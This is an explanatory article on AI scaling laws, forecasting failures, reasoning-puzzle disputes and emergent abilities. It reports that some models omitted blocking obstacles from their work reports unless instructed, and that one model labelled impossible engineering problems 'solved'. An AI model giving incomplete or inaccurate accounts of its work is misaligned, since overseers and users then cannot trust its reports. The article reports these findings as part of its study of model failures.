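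$$\frac{E_{\text{group}}(C)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(C)}=\gamma\,C^{\Delta\beta}$$

Here γ reflects the initial gap, and Δβ measures how the gap changes with compute. If Δβ is negative, the group improves faster than the baseline and the gap closes. If it is positive, the gap widens, even if both errors are falling.

The gaps between academic subjects narrowed as compute increased. With one of the text collections, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and engineering questions at the lowest compute budget, and within 5% at the highest. A ratio that falls from 1.29 to 1.05 over a hundredfold increase in compute shrinks by about 10% for each factor of ten. At that rate, another factor of ten would bring it to 0.95, making the loss lower on humanities questions. Nothing in the data suggests that this would happen, so a law of this kind is safer for describing a trend than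 for making long-range forecasts.

As the training budget grew, the gap with American English narrowed slightly for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English, and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. With the same text collection, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but at the highest budget they trailed American English by about 5% and 2%. Varieties with more speakers online tended to improve faster. Making the model larger changed the gaps, but training a model of fixed size on more text did not.

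Nigerian users still gained from scale, but less than American users did. It is also uncertain how far this applies to chatbots, because the largest compute budget was about a three-thousandth of GPT-3's. Held and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted text, which may not translate directly into how well a chatbot answers people who write that way.

### Forecasts of explosive growth

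Forecasting provides the clearest recent case of a failure that grows with capability. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed models the rising part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of possible later values. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single measure of capability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.62 for simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, but +0.61 for series that grew linearly before a similar drop.

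More capable models were better at detecting exponential growth and extended it further, which pushed the top of their forecast range far above the actual values. In Llama 3.1, both greater size and post-training made the errors larger. The problem would not show up in most forecasting benchmarks, which test whether models can predict if a value will pass some threshold. In a test based on a strategy game, more capable models did better on such yes-or-no questions, but their long-range forecasts of the values themselves were worse.

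The simulated epidemics always stopped growing, so a model lost points every time it gave continued growth a reasonable chance. American measles records from 1928 to 1962 are a fairer test, because the researchers included mild seasons as well as severe ones. On these records, more capable models still forecast better than less capable ones two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

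Some of this failure came from the prompt, because most of these tests presented the numbers without a label. Adding one sentence that said the measles series described a communicable disease moved the 20-week correlation from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models with enough data. For COVID-19, naming the country and start date moved the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference. The models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions, so they had the relevant knowledge but did not use it well in the forecast.

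### The Illusion of Thinking: a missing ability or a badly posed test

The best-known dispute over a failure of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero past a certain size. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. The Apple team concluded that the models could not develop general problem-solving methods.

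Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test was badly posed. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the Apple team had scored these cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, some models stopped partway and wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. On this reading, the models could produce the method, and the test measured whether they would write out thousands of moves.

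However, output limits do not explain where the failures began. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the 64,000 tokens available were enough for a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi, but most models failed before nine disks. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help, even though the models then only had to follow it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on a 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. The models may also have been able to write the program mostly from memory, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. This evidence supports the view that the models could not reliably follow a procedure and did better on puzzles they had seen more often.

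The abruptness of the collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because a small, constant error rate can produce a steep fall. If each move has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, a model will finish eight disks 77% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time and 12 disks 2% of the time. But a constant error rate does not explain why Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten.

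In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both arguments on a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat that held four, though it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. They also let it solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but it still began to fail at around eight disks.

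In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), Utsho, Ameen and colleagues extended the test to nine puzzles and six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They again found sharp falls in accuracy, often of more than 50%, past a threshold that depended on the puzzle. They argue that the accuracy of genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt fall points to brittle shortcuts. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which assumes a constant chance of error per move, predicts a sharp fall for any imperfect solver.

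Much of the River Crossing result therefore came from a mistake in the test. The Tower of Hanoi result did show that the models of 2025 could not reliably carry out hundreds of simple steps in text. This limit is much narrower than an inability to reason, and users can often avoid it by asking for a program and running it.

### Recognising an impossible problem

Lawsen also suggested that some models scored zero because they had correctly recognised that a puzzle was impossible. A model can recognise that a problem is impossible and still give an answer. Yang and Wang (2026) found this in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, which gave 12 recent models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In half the problems, the load or speed was beyond the point where the beam would collapse or the disk would burst, so the right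 response was to say that the problem could not be solved.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Astra rejected all 20 impossible beams in the main test. The older Claude Opus 5 rejected one, although it could calculate the collapse load precisely when asked separately. Some of its replies stated that the load was too high but still reported the problem as "solved". The original wording left an assumption about the beam's support unstated, which might excuse some of these answers, but Opus 5 still rejected only four of the 20 when Yang and Wang added it.

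They then wrote new problems with every assumption spelled out, and asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed. Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the possible ones. It could recognize impossible designs, but did not do so when asked for a full set of results. Opus 5.5 did not need the separate question, so the failure shrank from one version to the next, though it is unclear how much model size contributed.

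### Members of the public asking for medical advice

A user with a medical problem doesn't know which question will get the right answer. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the condition might be and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source.

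When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and they did not always include the right condition in their final answer when a model suggested it. Tests with simulated patients, played by a language model, did not predict these problems.

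The random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that these chatbots did not help people do better than their usual sources. It doesn't show why the models did so much better alone. Models working alone had the whole description and a question written by researchers, and no person had to interpret their answers, so the 60-point gap combines several effects, not just bad prompting. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Still, a test that gives a model all the facts would greatly overestimate how well its users will do.

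### Errors and repairs in deployed products

Evidence from products on the market is more current but harder to interpret. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, before the US midterm elections, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website.

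A wrong answer about a registration deadline might come from old training data, a failed web search, a missing safeguard or a vague question. An overall error rate does not separate these causes. It also measures the whole product on the day of the test, and Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's election answers.

A fix that changes only the prompt can be more informative. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models were therefore able to report the obstacles, but often didn't unless instructed. People who use the same models in other software without those instructions may still get reports that omit such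 obstacles.

The developer ran and reported these tests itself, and outsiders can rarely make such a clean comparison. When a company updates a chatbot, it may change the model, its standing instructions, its search tools and its safeguards at once. Users also change what they ask as they learn what works. A drop in complaints after an update could therefore be due to the larger model, the better prompt or the more experienced users.

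## Training runs at several sizes and the laws fitted to them

When a company releases a larger model, it has usually also changed the training data, architecture and post-training, so outsiders can't tell how much the extra size contributed. A scaling ladder avoids most of this confusion. Researchers train a series of models with the same recipe and increasing compute budgets, fit a curve to their losses, and use it to predict the loss at a budget they have not tried. Some forecasts have come within a fraction of a percent of the final loss. Others were badly off because of how the researchers trained the small models, which formula they chose or how they fitted it.

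### How a scaling ladder works

Since training compute is roughly 6ND, the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. With 10²¹ FLOP, a 1-billion-parameter model can train on about 167 billion tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model on about 17 billion. The model size with the lowest loss usually lies between the extremes.

To find the best model size for a given training budget, researchers train models of several sizes at that budget and plot the final loss against the logarithm of the size. The points form a U shape, and researchers fit a parabola to them to estimate the size with the lowest loss. They repeat this at several budgets, then fit one power law to the best sizes and another to the losses at those sizes. Extending both to the budget of a large run gives a recommended model size and a forecast of its loss.

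Another method fits a single formula for the loss, with N and D as inputs, to all the runs at once. This uses every run, including those far from the best size, but the forecast depends more on the formula being right.

Both methods assume that the small models are well tuned. Every training run has settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 it was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. The smallest models needed the widest search for good settings, because only 7.9% of the settings tried at 4 million parameters came close to the best result, compared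 with 28.1% at 134 million. Scattered results among the smallest models may therefore reflect poor tuning, even when the loss of well-tuned models follows a power law.

### The first law for language models

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted one power law for parameters, one for data and one for compute:

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

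The law for parameters applies when there is plenty of data, the law for data when the model is large enough, and the law for compute when the developer divides the compute in the best way. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10 to the power −0.050 is 0.89. Ten times the parameters cuts it by 16%, and ten times the data cuts it by 20%.

Increasing compute by a given factor reduces the loss less than increasing model size or text by the same factor, because a developer has to split the compute between the two. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. By that estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on less than twice as much text. Developers mostly followed this advice for two years and trained models of very different sizes on about 300 billion tokens each.

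The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss. The curve had a visible lump where the best models went from one layer to two, and Kaplan and colleagues left the one-layer networks out of their fit. Olsson and colleagues later found that ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads, which might explain the lump. A law fitted only to the smallest networks could have failed to predict the change at two layers.

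### The Chinchilla law

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and reached a different conclusion about how to spend compute. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they estimated the best allocation by three methods. All three implied that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should buy a model about three times as large, trained on about three times as much text. Their third method fitted this formula:

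$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant 1.69 is the lowest possible loss, which only an infinitely large model trained on infinite data would reach. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

DeepMind already had a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher, which had trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. The formula gives these losses for the two models:

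| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute, 6ND | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Irreducible loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Loss from finite parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited training text adds almost five times as much to its loss as its limited size does. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03 relative to Gopher's, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.09.

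Although the difference was only about 0.06, Chinchilla did better on the great majority of tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. This is good evidence for the new allocation, but some of the gain may have come from the better optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) that Hoffmann and colleagues also gave Chinchilla. They had only these two runs at large scale and none at intermediate scales. They also saw signs that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute budgets, so a straight-line fit could overestimate it.

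### Why the two laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues used one learning rate schedule for all their runs, which Hoffmann and colleagues suspected made short training look worse than it is. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss, but the losses Kaplan and colleagues recorded partway through came from models whose learning rate was still high.

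In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the Kaplan result on two datasets, then changed one thing at a time to find why it differed from the Chinchilla law. They found three causes: Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation done by the network's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of short runs, and used the same optimiser settings for models of all sizes. After Porian and colleagues corrected all three, the best model size grew roughly as the square root of compute, as in the Chinchilla law, even without lowering the learning rate at the end of training.

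In Kaplan and colleagues' runs, the learning rate rose slowly over the first 3,000 steps, during which a model processed almost 1.6 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a 10-million-parameter model needs only 200 million tokens, so it would finish training before reaching its full learning rate. At low compute budgets, an even smaller model trained for longer would then look best. The best model size therefore seems too small at these budgets and seems to grow too fast with compute.

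Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's count left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a vector, which holds most of the parameters in the smaller networks. A network with two layers of width 128 has about 0.4 million parameters without the table and 6.8 million with it. A network with six layers of width 4,288 has 1.3 billion without it and 1.5 billion with it. The second network is therefore about 3,400 times as large as the first if the table is left out, but 225 times as large if it is included. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

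Lourie and colleagues found that six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's finding, because Lourie and colleagues measured how well a law predicts the loss, while Pearce and Song looked at how the best model size grows. Near the best size, the loss hardly changes with model size, so a law can predict the loss well and still be a poor guide to how large to make the model.

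### An error in the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla paper also contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from their position and colour in a published chart, then refitted the same formula.

| | Published fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Parameter term | 406.4 / N^0.34 | 482.0 / N^0.348 |
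| Data term | 410.7 / D^0.28 | 2,085 / D^0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |
| Predicted loss of Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |

The published formula put the best ratio at about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20, in line with their other two methods. The refit removes this contradiction. The original fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values so small that the program stopped too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published formula even less accurate.

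The original paper also gave very narrow margins of error. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. Their own margins are wide for some constants. The constant in the data term, 2,085, has a standard error of 1,293, because raising both it and the exponent can leave the term nearly unchanged over the range of the data.

Constants that fit the data about equally well can give different forecasts beyond it. For a model with about 32 times Chinchilla's parameters and 32 times its training tokens, and so about a thousand times the compute, the published formula predicts a loss of 1.78 and the refit predicts 1.86. Starting from a loss of 1.94, Kaplan and colleagues' compute law predicts 1.37 for the same increase in compute. Their law has no minimum loss, and this prediction is below the supposed minimum in both versions of the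 Chinchilla law. The comparison is rough because the tokens and training text were different, but *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* makes the same point with a plot in which the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves are close together over some range and then separate.

### Forecasts of much larger runs

Predicting the final loss of an unfinished run tests a scaling law better than fitting finished runs does, since a flexible enough curve can match almost any set of points. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a prediction. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company used the fit to predict the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. According to the report, the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI did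 not publish GPT-4's size, data or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

Will Held and the Marin community released the Delphi ladder in May 2026, and it is open to inspection. Marin is a project of the nonprofit Open Athena that develops language models in public. The ladder's models share an architecture and, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a single training mixture drawn from web, code and mathematics collections. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 81 small runs with about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and seven larger ones for testing: three at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³.

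The recipe specifies how to set the learning rate as the amount of text grows, so that small and large runs stay comparable. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, or about 25 per parameter. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team registered its forecast in advance and predicted the largest run's final loss to within 0.2%, using runs with about a three-hundredth of the compute. Registration stops researchers from choosing the formula after seeing the result.

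An error of 0.2% is small in terms of compute too. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a model of this size would need about 11% more compute to lower its loss by 0.2%. It would need about 1.7 times its original compute to lower its loss by 1%, so a forecast that is off by 1% can be quite wrong about how much compute a given loss requires.

The 0.2% figure comes from a single run and may overstate the method's accuracy. *Meta Models* gives the Delphi team's average error over all seven test runs as 0.018. For a loss between 2 and 3, an error of 0.2% would be at most 0.006. If both figures use the same measure of loss, the forecast for the largest run was more accurate than those for the smaller runs were on average, which suggests some luck.

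The choice of formula also made a large difference to the error. *Meta Models* fitted the standard Chinchilla formula to the same 81 runs, and the formula's average error on the seven test runs was 0.149, about eight times that of the Delphi forecast and more than twice the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. A machine-learning method that corrected the formula's mistakes had an average error of 0.009, but its error on the largest run was 0.032. That analysis also came after the runs had finished.

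*Skaling* (2026) found a similar weakness on another collection of runs. The Chinchilla formula adds the parameter and data terms, so extra text reduces the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the two terms interact. Combining the two approaches reduced the average error on 112 expensive test runs to 0.6%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's error.

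Shortening the ladder also makes forecasts worse. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) refitted the Delphi data with more of the larger models held out, and the predicted loss became inaccurate. The 300-fold extrapolation was therefore achieved with one carefully built ladder, and a shorter or less uniform one might not do as well.

### Forecasting a different kind of model

Most large models now use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parameters. Marin has made public forecasts for these models too. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token, came within 1% of its registered forecast. Its recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory and 3.6 times as efficient on the hardware the team used. A law fitted to the Delphi recipe would have predicted the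 wrong loss for this model, so the team needed a new ladder of training runs for the new recipe.

Marin's latest run is a 535-billion-parameter model with 23 billion active parameters. It finished training on November 5, 2026, after 18 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 25 times as much as the largest Delphi run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the public forecast came from runs 300 times smaller. The team planned to improve the model during training, so it treated the forecast as the minimum performance it expected. It changed the mixture of training text partway through. Any difference between the forecast and the final loss would combine errors in the scaling law with the effect of those changes, so this is a less clean test of the law than Delphi.

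A loss forecast also assumes that training runs without failures. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes several problems that the team found before launch. In about one run in ten, a numerical error made the weights of the output layer collapse roughly once every 10,000 steps. Another design seemed stable until the team raised a learning rate by 20%, when the training updates began to show growing spikes. Problems like these could easily fail to appear in a few short runs, and no fitted curve would have predicted them.

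### When the training text runs out

The Chinchilla law assumes that no training text is repeated. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a 1-trillion-parameter model should train on 21 trillion tokens, and a 10-trillion-parameter model on 216 trillion. A developer without that much good text has to repeat what is available.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a correction in 2023. They replaced the number of tokens in the formula with an effective number, which grows more slowly once the text repeats:

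$$D_{\text{effective}}=U+U R^{*}\left(1-e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The estimated value of the constant R* is about 15. Four passes through the data are then worth one pass through a fresh dataset 3.7 times as large, so a little repetition is almost as good as new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to a fresh dataset about 10.5 times as large, and no amount of repetition is worth more than one 16 times as large. A law fitted only to single-pass runs would not capture these diminishing returns.

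Repetition can also raise the loss, because a large model that sees the same text many times starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting new text. This is called overfitting. The Chinchilla formula cannot represent it, because at a fixed amount of data its loss always falls as the model grows. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a formula whose curve can bend or turn upwards. It extrapolated considerably better than the Chinchilla formula and Muennighoff's on their collection of tasks, but it has many more constants to estimate.

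How soon repeating data stops helping depends on the training method. In 2025, researchers who limited themselves to 200 million tokens found that the usual approach of adding parameters and passes over the data led to overfitting. The best weight decay, a setting that keeps the weights small, was 30 times the standard value, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The researchers also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, and estimated that the combined method could match their baseline with about a fifth of the data.

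Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) use a similar approach to derive a new scaling law in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*. For 10²⁹ FLOP and 5 trillion tokens, the law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla law does, spread over many models. They report that their rule for setting hyperparameters stayed close to the best values at 16 times the compute used to fit it. That supports using the approach a little beyond the data, but 10²⁹ FLOP is a much larger extrapolation.

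These results show that the loss can keep falling even when text is scarce, because developers can use compute for repetition and averaging. The gains from that compute will probably follow a different curve from the one for fresh text.

### Better data and better algorithms

A ladder holds the recipe fixed, but developers keep improving their recipes. To separate the sources of improvement, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model recipes from different years between 2019 and 2025 with training text from different years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text was worth a 12.0-fold increase in compute and the newer model recipes a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they were worth roughly 44 times the compute.

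Patel and Han could not compare these models by their loss, because loss on any collection of text favours models trained on similar text. They instead used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which are noisier. The experiment also used only about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. Patel and Han suggest that careful selection matters more for small models, which have little capacity to waste. Very strict filtering can hurt a large model, because less text remains and the model has to repeat it. The figures of 12.0 and 3.7 are therefore poor guides to the balance in today's largest runs.

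The small scale probably also understates the value of better designs. Many of them, such as changes that keep training stable, mainly make it possible to use more compute, so a small model that already trains without trouble gains little from them. Lourie and colleagues found an example even among models of at most 268 million parameters. Transformers contain normalisation steps, which keep the numbers passing through the network within a reasonable range, and the advantage of placing these steps before each layer's main computation grew with model size.

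A developer who tests an improvement only on small models may therefore reject something valuable. Dependence on scale also makes it hard to measure how fast algorithms improve. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new methods at the 2025 budget, the old methods could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new methods would have looked only 2.5 times as efficient. The difference comes from the larger budget, so a forecast that treats it as algorithmic progress and then adds growth in compute counts it twice.

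### Why the loss might follow a power law

Researchers have several explanations for why such different networks produce similar curves. The geometric explanation is that a model divides the space of possible inputs into regions and learns an approximate answer for each. Halving the width of every region takes four times as many regions in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. The error would then fall as a power of the model's size, with a smaller exponent when the data vary in more dimensions. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan derived an exponent of about 4 divided by the number of dimensions.

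The theory is hard to check against the fitted laws. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, and Chinchilla's 0.34 would imply about 12. The gap arises largely because the Chinchilla formula has a floor on the loss and Kaplan's does not, so testing the theory would also require an independent measurement of the number of dimensions.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed instead that a model learns many separate skills, starting with the ones that are useful most often. If the skills' usefulness falls as a power law, so does the loss. For example, suppose the second skill is worth a quarter as much as the first, the third a ninth as much, and so on. The skills left to learn after the first ten are then together worth about a tenth as much as the first, and those left after the first hundred about a hundredth as much. Each skill could appear suddenly while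 the total loss fell smoothly.

In the simplest version of this theory, the exponent for data should always be smaller than the exponent for parameters, because a rare skill takes up no more room in the model than a common one but needs far more text to provide enough examples. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla law and found a parameter exponent of 0.348, which implies a data exponent of about 0.26, but they found 0.366. Either real models are more complicated than the theory, or the fitted exponents are less reliable than they look.

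A third group of theories, including work by Blake Bordelon and colleagues, uses simplified networks that can be solved exactly. Training data vary a lot in a few ways and slightly in many others, and these networks learn the largest variations first. When the variations shrink as a power law from largest to smallest, the remaining error also falls as a power law, both as the network grows and as training continues.

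All these accounts trace the power law to the data, which yields a smaller improvement at each step. That would explain why the shape of the network makes so little difference. It also implies that very different data could change the slope. But none of the theories can yet calculate the constants for a real language model from its training text, so developers still have to train models of several sizes to find them.

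### What a scaling law leaves out

Scaling laws relate loss to compute, but they don't predict when anyone will train a model of a given size. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their own trends had to break down by about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, because the predicted loss would otherwise fall below what the available data allowed. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, and warned that the figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3's training compute came within a factor of three of it later the same year. To predict when models will reach a given loss, a forecaster needs separate assumptions about spending, chips, electricity and data.

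The law gives the lowest loss for a chosen amount of training compute. It doesn't determine how much a developer should spend, and it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text costs more to train to a given loss but less to use, so companies with many users often train on far more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla did. Patel and Han put the ratio in some leading models at up to 100 times Chinchilla's, or about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

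The constants hold only for the training recipe and test text used to fit them, so one laboratory's law cannot be used to judge another's models. Most of the tokens that count towards the loss are also irrelevant to any particular task. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". A forecast of the loss can be accurate to within 0.2% without showing whether the model will be able to write a working program.

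## From loss to task scores

Pretraining loss is an average over many tokens, so it can hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one token in a thousand is the result of a sum, and that a larger model lowers the loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.5. The probability it gives the right result is then about 61%, up from 5%. If nothing else changed, the overall loss would fall by only 0.0025, or about 0.1% of a loss of 2. That is within the 0.2% margin of Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model, so a model could get much better at arithmetic with no visible effect on its scaling curve.

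Researchers therefore use separate methods to predict downstream accuracy, a model's score on a task. Accuracy has proved much harder to predict than loss, partly because scores on difficult tasks often stay at zero, or at the level of guessing, over a wide range of model sizes.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3's accuracy stayed close to zero as training compute rose by several factors of ten, then jumped with the 13-billion-parameter version, which was trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while some trained with 3 to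 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

A flat trend could mislead people about why a model fails. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance with one example in the prompt, and Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute, kept the one-directional design and still beat chance.

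Wei and colleagues cautioned that better data or training can lower the scale at which an ability appears. This soon happened with MMLU. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA outscored the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with less compute, because its developers used more text and filtered it better.

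### How strict scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has *n* tokens and the model has a probability *p* of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the chance of an exact match, with every token right, is:

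$$\text{exact match}\approx p^{\,n}=e^{-n\ell}$$

Here ℓ is the loss per answer token, −log *p*. The table applies the formula to a ten-token answer.

| Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Per-token accuracy rises by the same amount at each step, but exact match rises by about 1 percentage point, then 9, then 49. Progress looks steady when wrong tokens are counted, but giving credit only for perfect answers makes an ability seem to appear suddenly. Small tests make the jump look sharper. On a 100-question test, the first model would score zero about nine times out of ten, and the second about a quarter of the time.

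Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned relatives on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

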